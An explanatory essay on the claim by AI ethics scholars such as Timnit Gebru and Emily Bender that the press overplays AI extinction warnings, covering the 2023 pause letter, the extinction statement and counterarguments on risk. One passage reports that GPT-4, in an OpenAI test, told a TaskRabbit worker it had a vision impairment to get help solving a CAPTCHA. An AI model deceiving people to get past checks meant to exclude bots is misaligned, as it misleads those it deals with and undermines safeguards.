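# The charge by AI ethics scholars that the press amplifies AI extinction warnings

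## Who the critics are and how the complaint began

Since 2023, a group of researchers who study the social effects of artificial intelligence (AI) have argued that the press gives too much weight to warnings that AI could wipe out humanity. They say these warnings exaggerate what the technology can do and draw attention away from harm that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, exploited labour, surveillance and false information. Extinction risk, which many writers call "existential risk", is the possibility that advanced AI kills all humans or permanently ends human control of the future. Some of the field's best-known scientists take that possibility seriously, so AI researchers disagree with each other as well as with journalists.

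The critics have faulted journalists, AI companies and people who write open letters, sometimes all in the same paragraph. They began criticizing journalists in 2022, a year before extinction warnings became part of the complaint.

### The critics and their institute

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, became known for a study, written with Joy Buolamwini, of how often facial recognition software fails to identify women of colour. Google hired her in 2018, according to TIME's *Why Timnit Gebru Isn't Waiting for Big Tech to Fix AI's Problems*, to help keep its AI products from perpetuating racism and other inequalities. She co-led the company's Ethical AI team until December 2020. A year later she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a small independent research group, and became its executive director. She said in The Markup's *Building Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2022)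 that she founded it because military bodies and large technology companies pay for most AI research and so decide what it is for. She wanted a place where researchers could look for harms "without being persecuted".

Emily Bender is a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, where she has taught since 2004 and directs a master's programme in computational linguistics. Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team with Gebru. She later joined Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, and was its chief ethics scientist during the events of 2023. Alex Hanna, a sociologist, also worked on Google's Ethical AI team before moving to DAIR, where she is director of research. She and Bender host the podcast *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000* and wrote the book *The AI Con* (2025).

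Meredith Whittaker helped organise the 2018 walkout of Google employees, co-founded the AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI, and in 2022 became president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal. She signed neither of the two documents central to this history, a 2021 research paper and a 2023 public statement.

### *Stochastic Parrots*

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, is about large language models, programs that learn from enormous quantities of text to predict the next word. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, runs on one. The title compares such a model to a parrot. Gebru told The Markup that a parrot speaking in coherent sentences would impress most people, but the bird would only be repeating things.

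Gebru's summary of the paper's warnings begins with energy use. Larger models need more computing power, and the people harmed by the effects on the climate almost never benefit from the models. The second warning is that models absorb the dominant views of the people who write most online. Companies assume that so much internet text must contain diverse views, but access to the internet is unequal. Models also lag behind social change because they learn from text that predates it. The last warning is that fluent output can hide errors. In the paper's example, Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" post as "attack them", with nothing in the translation to suggest a mistake, and police arrested him.

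These dangers arise because people treat a machine that understands nothing as if it understood, and none of them requires the machine to want anything. The authors' later objection to extinction warnings rests on the same view of what a language model is.

Google's managers objected to the paper before it appeared. In late November 2020, as Tom Simonite reported in Wired, an executive, Megan Kacholia, ordered Gebru to retract it. Within days Gebru was out of the company. She says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. She had also been complaining of racism and sexism at work, so the paper was probably not the only cause. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021. When the paper came out that March, it listed Mitchell as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" and her affiliation as "The Aether".

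The press was not hostile to Bender and her co-authors in this episode. Bender's University of Washington page on *Stochastic Parrots* lists coverage of the paper, including MIT Technology Review and VentureBeat reports from December 2020, three months before the paper was published.

### The 2022 quarrel over language models

On 15 April 2022 The New York Times Magazine published a long article by Steven Johnson, "A.I. Is Mastering Language. Should We Trust What It Says?" Johnson wrote about GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, and traced the company's founding to a private dinner in Silicon Valley in 2015 (extract at New Savanna, 2022). He asked whether GPT-3 was producing its own ideas or only rephrasing what it had taken in. He suggested that if the models did show some emergent intelligence, they might lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at all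 kinds of tasks.

Gebru objected to the whole approach. Researchers with very little money work to uncover harms, she told The Markup that May, and then a journalist from a popular outlet talks to executives at AI start-ups and the piece becomes "look at this magical thing". She went on to make a more general charge:

- The press is supposed to be a check on power.
- By treating language models as magical beings instead of things that people made, journalists were adding to the power that Silicon Valley already had.

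Besides being concerned about the accuracy of the language, she argued that if the public thinks of a model as an intelligent being, the company that built it can more easily avoid its responsibility to make it safe.

Bender had spent a weekend writing a point-by-point reply to Johnson, which she published as *On NYT Magazine on AI: Resist the Urge to be Impressed* (Bender, 2022). In a newspaper essay that May, *Look behind the curtain* (Bender, 2022), she added that admiring articles about GPT-3 lend credibility to other products sold as AI, including some marketed as able to identify criminals or the mentally ill. Johnson replied to Gebru on Twitter that "taking LLMs [large language models] seriously" is not just "AI hype".

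Johnson was less credulous than Gebru's description suggests. He warned that if the models promised more than they could deliver, general intelligence would retreat "once again to the distant horizon". Wladawsky-Berger (2022), summarising the article, found a number of arguments in it against reading the models' achievements as progress toward that goal. The article also quotes Bender, and a notice from her university's linguistics department listed it among three recent places where she had discussed the state of the field (Parvi, 2022). But Gebru objected to the framing, and the article was still a story about whether machines are becoming intelligent, even though it quoted a sceptic.

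Her complaint to The Markup was about hype, meaning claims that overstate what AI systems can do. The claims she objected to were admiring, and she did not raise extinction. The idea that frightening claims can also overstate a machine's powers carried over into 2023.

### The pause letter

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Two weeks after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter dated 22 March. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, and outside experts were to audit compliance.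 It also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to tell real media from synthetic, and legal liability for harm that AI causes. More than 1,100 people had signed by the evening of 28 March, according to Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk.

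The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter, but two of its questions mean much the same thing: whether humanity should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and whether it should "risk loss of control of our civilization". The letter also includes questions about propaganda and the automation of jobs.

The letter's opening sentence cites "extensive research" for the claim that machines with "human-competitive intelligence" could gravely endanger humanity, and the first footnote lists twelve works as that research. *Stochastic Parrots*, Bender and Gebru's paper, comes first in the alphabetical list, directly above Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the book that did most to popularise the fear of losing control to machines.

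Several people on that list were unhappy to be there. Bender called some of the letter's claims "unhinged" on Twitter. Mitchell gave a fuller answer in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, published on 31 March. She found it unclear what would count as more powerful than GPT-4. She also said the letter took many questionable ideas as given, and so put forward priorities and a narrative that benefit the institute's supporters. (The Musk Foundation is a major donor to the institute.) "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said.

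Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose work the letter also cited, said in the Reuters report that some very important risks that are not existential "don't receive the same kind of Hollywood-level attention". She does not dismiss existential risk, and her own paper argued that present-day AI could worsen existential threats, without reaching human-level intelligence, by influencing decisions about matters such as nuclear war and climate change. Her complaint therefore differs from that of Bender and Gebru, who regard the powerful machine minds described in the letter as imaginary.

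Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Reuters that citing someone "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence", not the whole letter. The citation was a poor fit even for that sentence, which concerns systems with human-competitive intelligence. Bender and colleagues had written about the harm of crediting a text predictor with intelligence.

### The DAIR statement

On the same day, 31 March, the four listed *Stochastic Parrots* authors replied together on DAIR's website. Only Gebru worked at DAIR, although one news report, *Ethicists fire back at 'AI Pause' letter*, placed all four there. In the summary that opens their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they wrote that the harms of "so-called AI" are "real and present" and follow from the acts of the people and corporations that deploy it.

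Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) support several of the letter's recommendations, and say they had proposed them in 2021. One is "provenance and watermarking systems", which record where a piece of media came from or mark it as synthetic. But they argue that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadow these proposals and steer discussion toward imagined "powerful digital minds". Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes the first phrase. They trace the fear to longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions, and call it a dangerous ideology that ignores the actual harms of AI systems now in use.

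They then list three harms that, they say, the letter does not address. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reproduces the list:

- "worker exploitation and massive data theft" for the profit of a few companies;
- an explosion of synthetic media, which reproduces oppression and endangers the supply of reliable information;
- the concentration of power in few hands.

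The accusation is too sweeping. The letter did raise the question of whether machines should flood the public with "propaganda and untruth", and it said such decisions should not fall to "unelected tech leaders". But it did not mention exploited workers or the taking of data. The institute later said in a list of frequently asked questions, which Fox Business quoted, that it did care about present harms, including discrimination, misinformation, effects on labour and environmental damage.

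Gebru and colleagues mention the press only in the next paragraph. They wrote that a letter of this kind from a longtermist organisation did not surprise them, but that they were "dismayed" by the number of computing professionals who had signed it "and the positive media coverage it has received". They named no newspaper and gave no example, and the word "positive" makes this a complaint about approval more than about the amount of coverage. The approval worried them because, they argued, it is dangerous to "distract ourselves" with a fantasy of AI utopia or apocalypse. They added that language that inflates what the systems can do makes people imagine a sentient being behind the text, so that they trust its output too readily and blame the machine for what its makers did, when accountability "properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders".

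A footnote addresses eugenics, which the letter had listed among technologies with "potentially catastrophic" effects that society had managed to pause. Gebru and colleagues replied that eugenics is actually harmful, not just potentially so, and is still practiced today.

The statement calls for laws that would make companies show clearly when people are looking at synthetic media, and document and disclose their training data and model architectures. It also says companies should be responsible for building safe tools and accountable for what their products put out. The two camps had more policy in common than the tone of the exchange suggests. The pause letter had requested similar measures on liability and auditing, and Gebru had told The Markup a year earlier that the burden of proof should be on the companies and that she wanted to "slow them down".

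The authors agreed with the letter that unelected technology leaders should not make decisions about AI, but wrote that academics with financial ties to Silicon Valley should not either. They wanted a say for the people AI affects most, such as migrants facing automated border controls, workers traumatised by filtering the output of generative systems, and artists whose work companies take. They also rejected the letter's idea of giving society time to "adapt". They argued that the race to build ever larger systems is "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive", in the wording PC Gamer quotes, and that regulation can change such decisions. They closed by agreeing that "it is indeed time to act", and asked readers to worry about the companies' exploitative practices instead of imaginary minds.

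Most of the statement concerns the letter's authors and the companies. Gebru criticized the press more directly in an open letter to news media that she signed, which Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns* describes. The signers objected that "tech CEOs and their public relations departments" had for too long defined coverage of technology's risks, while the harms fell on the signers' own communities. Readers can check this complaint about whom reporters treat as an authority against the names that appear in news stories.

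### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in California, released a one-sentence statement. As Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, it said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers, executives and others signed it, including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make current AI possible.

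In March the critics had been responding to a nonprofit that wanted the companies to pause. The argument changed when Altman and Hassabis, the heads of two leading companies, signed a one-sentence warning of extinction that did not call for a pause or name any rule they would have to follow. Anyone who already believed that talk of powerful machines served the industry now had another reason to think so, although it is impossible to tell from a signature alone whether the signer's motive was commercial or sincere.

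Bender's *Media* page lists a 1 June appearance on a BBC Radio 4 science programme, under the title "AI and human extinction". In August she and Hanna, by then DAIR's director of research, answered the statement in Scientific American. They wrote that the real threat of AI is wrongful arrests, widening surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography, "and not the imagined potential to wipe out humanity".

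## The case that the press gives extinction warnings too much weight

In their Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Hanna and Bender accuse AI companies, the people who signed the extinction statement and "AI doomers", but not journalists. (Doomer is a mostly pejorative label for someone who thinks AI may well cause human extinction.) The subheading's phrase "glorified press releases about existential risks" refers to research papers, though it sounds like a complaint about news coverage. Hanna and Bender write that corporate AI laboratories justify their alarming talk with "pseudoscientific research reports". Their examples include a 155-page Microsoft paper that claimed to find "intelligence" in the output of GPT-4, and OpenAI's own technical reports on that model. OpenAI claimed that its systems could solve problems absent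 from their training data, and Hanna and Bender reply that nobody can test this while the company keeps the data secret. They say that doomers then cite this "junk science".

The critics have mostly kept to those targets since. When they mention journalists, it is usually for repeating statements from companies or open letters. The critics make five claims, and a reader could accept one without accepting the rest.

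### Reporting a speculative view as a debate

Bender's most direct criticism of the press concerns a Reuters story of 22 November 2023. Reuters reported, citing two unnamed sources, that several OpenAI researchers had written to the company's board shortly before it dismissed Sam Altman, warning of a discovery that could threaten humanity. One of the sources said that a new system called Q* could solve math problems at the level of grade-school students. Reuters said it could not verify the claims.

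Bender went through the story passage by passage in a long social media thread and asked why Reuters had published a claim it could not check. She also mocked the mathematics, saying a solar-powered calculator can do it more reliably, but this misses the sources' point that the ability suggested better reasoning.

Bender's main objection was to a background sentence in which the reporters wrote that computer scientists had long discussed the danger that highly intelligent machines might decide that destroying humanity was in their interest. She called this "both-sides-ing" and "an enormous disservice to the public". She saw no scientific debate to report, only billionaires paying for the science fiction they grew up with and philosophers putting the same ideas in fancy words.

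This is a charge of false balance, meaning coverage that gives a view more standing than its evidence or expert support warrants. Bender objects even to coverage that presents extinction as a debate rather than settled science, because she thinks people who make extraordinary claims have to prove them first. Gebru made the same complaint three years later in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026). She said that when she tells reporters "magical machine gods don't exist", they ask her how she knows. She thinks they should question the people making the claims instead.

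The argument about proof works well against a claim that an existing system such as Q* has a remarkable ability. It works less well against a warning about the future, because someone can reasonably worry about a machine that nobody has built yet. Bender also describes the doomers' idea as text machines "combusting into consciousness", but the Reuters sentence did not mention consciousness. That sentence was also accurate, since computer scientists had long discussed the danger and some of the most famous had signed the extinction statement six months earlier. Whether reporting their view counts as false balance depends on how much credibility it deserves, and Bender settles that by calling it "unscientific nonsense". One article also cannot show how often reporters cover the warnings this way.

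### Frightening claims as advertising

The critics also argue that a warning of extinction advertises the product. Bender wrote in the same thread that "if the 'AI' could take over the world, it must be something amazing". In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna define hype as talking up something that people must buy or invest in early or miss out on. Promises of an easier life do this openly, but Bender and Hanna argue that worst-case scenarios do it too, by making the people who build the technology look powerful, "if not godlike".

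Bender explained the idea more simply in late 2025, on KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*. She said doomers believe that AI is real, imminent and inevitable, and that it will kill us all. Boosters share these beliefs except the last, and expect AI to solve our problems instead. The media often present the two groups as opposite ends of a spectrum, which she called "very misleading". If she is right, a reporter who balances a story by quoting one of each is quoting two people who both believe that very powerful AI is coming.

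Hanna added that doomers and boosters are often the same people or move in the same circles. Her example was *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario with two endings, one in which everyone dies. She said its lead author works at OpenAI, but he had left in 2024. The extinction statement would have been a better example, because the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind both signed it.

Bender's remarks in 2026 concern companies much more than the press. She joked in National Geographic that when companies say AI they mean "venture capitalists, please give us money". Tech Policy Lab, the University of Washington group to which she belongs, opens its notice *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) with a summary that blames the media for stories of AI ending humanity, but the remarks it quotes from her are about the companies. In April she told the BBC that the companies' alarms were part of a "pattern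 of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

Gebru puts more emphasis on control. She told Duran that billionaires who warn about AI are sending a coded message that the machine god will bring utopia if the good guys build it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She counts the 2023 pause letter and a similar one from 2015 as examples. She also connected the recent warnings to defence contracts and to the expected stock market listings of OpenAI and Anthropic, then added that the companies were now using the warnings as an excuse not to list. If the same warning can help sell shares and justify not selling them, it is hard to see what a company could do that would count against her theory.

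The critics are also divided, sometimes within a single text, on whether the people giving the warnings believe them. Bender and Hanna call AI "a con" in their book, but Bender wrote in her 2023 thread that OpenAI is staffed by people who really believe they are creating thinking machines. Gebru recalled asking Elon Musk in 2015 why he worried more about AI than about climate change. He answered that climate change would not kill every human and AI could. That was seven years before ChatGPT, which suggests that he was not simply promoting a chatbot.

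In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna write that people selling these tools sometimes seem to believe their own marketing, but that what matters is that they can sell it. A sincere warning can attract investors just as well as a cynical one. This makes it more plausible that extinction warnings serve as marketing, but it also means that a warning's commercial value is little evidence of whether it is true.

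The advice to reporters is sounder. In her thread, Bender discusses a test that OpenAI described when it released GPT-4. The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. Bender complained that OpenAI had not described the experimental settings, the input text or the output. A reporter can ask for those details without having an opinion about extinction.

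### Language that gives machines a will

In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (January 2026), Bender and Nanna Inie, a researcher at the IT University of Copenhagen, first criticize companies for selling their systems with words like "reasoning" and "hallucinating". They then criticize the media, which they say have "largely let" the companies "set the terms of the debate". They accept that accurate technical descriptions mean little to most readers, but say this "does not let journalists and researchers off the hook".

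They object to describing what a program does with words for thinking, such as "understand" or "recognize". They also object to making the program the subject of the sentence, as in "the model creates realistic video", because this leaves out the people who built it and the person using it. They dislike verbs of communication too, because saying a chatbot "lied" credits it with an intention to communicate.

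The complaint is old in computer science. Bender and Inie quote Drew McDermott, who warned in 1976 against "wishful mnemonics", or naming part of a program after the ability the programmer hopes it has. A researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" may fool other people and himself. McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" instead and then trying to convince someone that it understands anything.

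The advice for reporters is to describe what people use a system to do. Bender and Inie would ask what a model is "good for" instead of what it is "good at". On KQED, Bender reworded the sentence "AI needs lots and lots of data" to say that people who want to build these systems are amassing the data. She and Inie published more suggestions in June in the newsletter of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000.

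Bender would prefer to drop the term "AI" as well. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) she argues that people use it as if it referred to a coherent set of technologies, and it does not. *The AI Con* divides what companies sell under that name into five kinds of automation:

- making decisions, such as setting bail or approving loans;
- classifying things, such as matching a face to a photograph;
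- recommending products or posts;
- transcribing and translating;
- generating text and images.

Bender and Hanna argue that if a photo-sharpening tool and a fluent chatbot seem to run on the same "intelligence", each makes the other look more impressive. People then accept automation more readily where it can ruin someone's life, such as in deciding who gets social benefits. According to Cosmic Log's *How to hold the line against AI hype* (2025), Bender and Hanna recommend asking what any such product automates.

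Bender and Inie do not discuss extinction, but Bender made that connection in testimony to Congress, arguing that people who forget how much of the meaning they supply themselves can end up worrying about "fantasy scenarios instead of real-world risks and harms". Once readers imagine a mind behind the text, they can also imagine it wanting to harm them. Gebru holds AI companies responsible, saying in Democracy Now!'s *2026 Right Livelihood Awards Announced in Stockholm* (2026) that they design chatbots to make people believe in "some sort of superhuman brain". In a story about a machine that turns on humanity, the machine is the villain, and the company that built it may seem merely careless.

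The evidence supports only part of this. Bender and Inie cite research showing that people associate more competence with the term "artificial intelligence" than with terms such as "decision support systems". They also cite a 2025 article that found people who know less about AI are more likely to see it as magical. Both findings are about how capable the systems seem, not whom people blame when something goes wrong. Extinction warnings also do not have to excuse the builders. The pause letter asked for legal liability for harm that AI causes.

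The critics' view that these systems cannot reason was also easier to defend in 2023 than it is now. But the point about responsibility does not depend on that view. However capable a system is, a news story can name the people who built it and the people who decided to use it.

### Attention and regulation diverted from present harms

*The AI Con* opens at a US Senate forum on AI in late 2023, where Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, began by asking everyone for their "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability that machines will wipe out humanity. The answers ranged from 0 to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna write that such numbers come from fantasy, not data, and are "meant to grab headlines". They call the language of p(doom) "a ruse" that keeps people in awe of the technology and too distracted to see the damage it does every day.

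They then describe people for whom, they say, something like doom has already arrived. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters. Software had searched 49 million photographs and wrongly matched his driver's licence to a video of a theft. The detectives admitted the mistake only when he held the picture from the video next to his face. Three years later police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for eleven hours because of another false match. The person in the footage was not visibly pregnant. Both Williams and Woodruff are Black, as are most of the people known to have been falsely matched. Bender and Hanna also discuss apps that teenagers use to make fake nude pictures of classmates, and a system called "The Gospel" that the Israeli military used to select far more targets in Gaza.

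Some AI ethics scholars blame companies, politicians and investors for the distraction that extinction warnings create. In a 2023 thread, Bender told journalists not to be distracted by "the dazzling 'existential risk' hype". She suggested they instead investigate who has no way to challenge an automated decision, whose data companies are taking, whose labour those companies are exploiting, and what the systems do to the environment.

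Critics also argue that a government distracted by extinction warnings may regulate companies too lightly. In Scientific American, Hanna and Bender complained that AI executives had met President Biden in the summer of 2023 and made "toothless voluntary commitments" that hinted at theoretical catastrophes instead of addressing real harms. In September 2026, the heads of several technology companies also signed voluntary safety standards at the White House under President Trump. Two days later, Gebru said on the news programme Democracy Now! that the companies market their systems as "superintelligent" while lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation", so that nobody holds them liable under existing laws (Goodman, 2026, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*). She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

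Bender and Hanna argue that extinction talk distracts officials from present harms. Gebru argues that it gives AI companies a part in writing the rules, which could happen even if officials were paying close attention to those harms.

Other critics of the industry now make the distraction argument too. The BBC's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them* presents it as a theory that critics hold about the companies. Kayser-Bril (2026), head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, also directs the accusation at companies in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*. Kayser-Bril contrasts them with the American cigarette makers who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and responded to evidence that smoking was harmful by asking for more research. AI companies, Kayser-Bril argues, instead flood the discussion with possible future risks.

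Climate change gives Bender and Hanna another reason to doubt the doomers' priorities. In a passage that Eye magazine quotes, they write that people who care about the future of humanity ought to be working on it as hard as possible. Instead, Bender and Hanna see a rush to build larger models that use more energy. This is a fair challenge to the laboratories that warn about extinction while they build those models, but it is less fair to the signers of the pause letter, who wanted the laboratories to stop.

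It is also difficult to show that extinction talk caused the weak regulation. Companies generally prefer voluntary commitments to binding rules, and would probably have asked for voluntary ones anyway. Schumer's question took up part of one forum out of nine. And not everyone who raises the subject is helping the industry. In May 2026, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)* (Bender and Hanna, 2026) criticized Senator Bernie Sanders for hosting a panel on AI's existential threat with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Sanders may be mistaken about extinction, but he has spent his career attacking large corporations, which makes him an unlikely ally for companies trying to avoid regulation.

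### One field with two sides

Writers often describe the quarrel as a split between "AI ethics", which studies harms such as discrimination and surveillance, and "AI safety", which tries to prevent catastrophes from more advanced systems. As late as December 2025, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* described a "growing schism". The researchers had expected people who want AI to be harmless to work together against market pressure.

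Calling the dispute a schism implies that the two sides were once a single field, and the critics' account of the history leaves little room for that. Bender and Hanna trace their own work to Joseph Weizenbaum, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who built an early chatbot, ELIZA, in the 1960s. He was shocked by how readily people attributed agency to it, and spent the rest of his life as a critic of AI. They trace today's boosters to Marvin Minsky, who described humans as complicated machines and raised money from the Pentagon. Since they think doomers and boosters hold nearly the same position, doomers would belong to Minsky's line too. Hanna pointed out on KQED that many people who work on "AI alignment", the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, work in the industry and do not oppose building AI. On this view, reporters who describe the critics and the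 doomers as two wings of one field give the doomers a scholarly standing they have not earned.

Hanna and Bender judge scholarly standing by peer review, but that test excludes fewer people than they suggest. Yoshua Bengio attended Schumer's forum, and Hanna and Bender themselves introduce him in their book as the winner of one of computer science's highest honours. Shiri Dori-Hacohen criticized the pause letter in 2023 while taking existential risk seriously, so she does not fit on either side of the dispute.

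In *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas also reject the idea of two camps, but for nearly the opposite reason. They call it a "false binary" because the two communities overlap and their members hold many combinations of views. They want to prevent an "us-vs-them conflict", while Bender wants reporters to stop treating the doomers' position as part of a scientific debate.

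Bender and Gebru also differ somewhat from each other. Gebru, a computer scientist, wants her field to do something else, and told Democracy Now! that the pursuit of ever larger models shuts out other ways of building machine learning systems. Bender, a linguist, told Cosmic Log that she doesn't "think AI is a thing".

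## The case for covering extinction risk

People who want the press to report on extinction risk only have to show that the chance is too large to ignore, which is easier than proving that AI will kill everyone. This argument answers some of the critics' five claims better than others.

### A small chance of a very large loss

In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price starts from an ordinary safety rule: the worse a failure would be, the more unlikely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price co-founded Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he has a stake in the subject. He offers his title as a slogan and hopes people will remember it as easily as "correlation is not causation".

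People often compare risks by expected loss, the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose a faulty medical program is certain to kill 1,000 people, while another technology has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. The expected loss is 1,000 deaths from the first and 80,000 from the second. The two would be equal if the chance of extinction were 1 in 8 million. Price suggests a similar limit. He estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and treats that rate as a very crude upper bound on the risk people should accept from AI that threatens the species.

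In June 2023, about a month after the extinction statement, Nature published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. The editors compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand, and argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. Bender and Hanna make much the same argument. Price replied that the editors could not have had the expertise to dismiss scientists such as Stuart Russell so confidently. He argued that wrongly dismissing a real danger of this size would do far more harm than worrying about a false one, so the burden of proof falls on the people who dismiss it.

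Bender puts the burden of proof on the people who make the extraordinary claim. Her rule is a good one for deciding what to believe, while his is good for deciding what to guard against. A reporter who writes that some scientists fear extinction is not asking readers to believe it will happen.

The critics' best answer is that multiplying by 8 billion makes almost any probability look alarming, even a made-up one. Price points out that people who manage risks often have to work with rough expert judgments. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100. But the engineers who gave the warning had designed the system, as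 Price acknowledges, and nobody has yet built the machine that might end humanity. Price also dismisses the worry that his rule would forbid almost everything, arguing that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny, but Bender and Hanna reject those same estimates.

The rule also doesn't specify how many articles a newspaper should run. It sets a low threshold for taking a danger seriously, and a newspaper could satisfy it with a few careful articles a year. Price asks why people cannot care about both present and future risks, since regulation has to deal with both, but he accepts that time and money are limited. Newspapers also have limited space on their front pages.

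The Nature editorial is also evidence against the idea that the press simply passed the warnings on. A week later the Washington Post published an article that Price found similarly dismissive, in which critics said the claims sounded more like religion than research. National papers still publish such views. Jennifer O'Connell (2026), in *AI warnings sound like a drunk on a street corner*, a December column in the Irish Times, complained that those giving the warnings never seem able to name a company to shut down or a person to punish. Neither a handful of sceptical pieces nor Bender's one Reuters story can show what most coverage is like.

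### Too much compared with what

Critics who call the coverage excessive rarely say what baseline they are using. One possible baseline is the opinion of AI researchers. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent gave advanced AI at least a 10 percent chance of leading to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Most of those invited did not reply, and the survey is now three years old, but a worry this common is not a fringe view. By this baseline, a reporter who says researchers disagree about extinction risk is accurate, and the charge of false balance fails, though it would be wrong to imply that most researchers expect extinction.

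Estimates from famous people are a poorer guide. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists Geoffrey Hinton at 10 to 20 percent, Elon Musk at up to 20 percent, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, at 25 percent. But three well-known men are not a representative sample, and Amodei was giving the chance that things go "really, really badly", which could mean something less than extinction.

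Critics can also question whether AI researchers are experts on extinction. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who has long disputed the AI industry's claims, thinks AI is dangerous but does not expect it to wipe out humanity. Marcus (2026) argues in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that there is little reason to think people at AI companies understand how the world works outside their technical field. Designing a language model does not teach anyone how wars go or how a species dies out. This is a fair objection to treating a survey as a measurement of the risk. It is a weaker objection to using the survey as a record of what researchers think, which is what a reporter needs to know before calling something a debate.

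Judging coverage by public concern leads to a different conclusion. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a survey in which 77 percent of respondents worried about higher electricity rates. That would justify more stories about data centres and perhaps fewer about extinction. But this standard is partly circular, because people worry about what they read in the news.

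Bender and Hanna seem to have a third baseline in mind, the harm AI has already done. That harm includes the arrest of Robert Williams by Detroit police after a false facial recognition match, but no extinction, so this baseline would justify almost no extinction stories. The same standard would have kept the Challenger engineers out of the newspapers until the shuttle exploded, even though one of them, Roger Boisjoly, had warned of "a catastrophe of the highest order" in a memo six months earlier. Past harm is a good reason to cover wrongful arrests more, but a poor way to decide how much to cover a danger that people can only prevent in advance.

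### Warnings from people who sell no AI

The claim that extinction warnings are advertising is hard to apply to people who publicly criticize an AI company just before it goes public. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, presents itself as an AI safety company. On 18 November 2026, the day before its shares began trading, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 extinction statement, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signers wrote that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They accused it of using its safety branding to court investors and called it "not a safe AI company". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Center also said Anthropic had dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally and had lobbied to weaken safety bills. More than 1,000 people had signed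 by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute signed, as did Price, several founders of groups that campaign for a pause in AI development, and Nate Soares, who co-wrote a bestselling book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. It is hard to see what they would gain from Anthropic's sales. Some other signers do have a commercial interest, including Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded Musk's AI company xAI and now runs another. The text mentions loss of control but not extinction, which is probably why Marcus could sign it. The signatures don't show how many signers expect extinction, but they do show that some of the best-known people who expect it are willing to attack a leading AI company when it has the most to lose.

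Employees are harder to classify. Lichtenberg reports that in July 2026, more than 1,100 people at leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. They make their living from AI but asked for something that could slow their own employers down.

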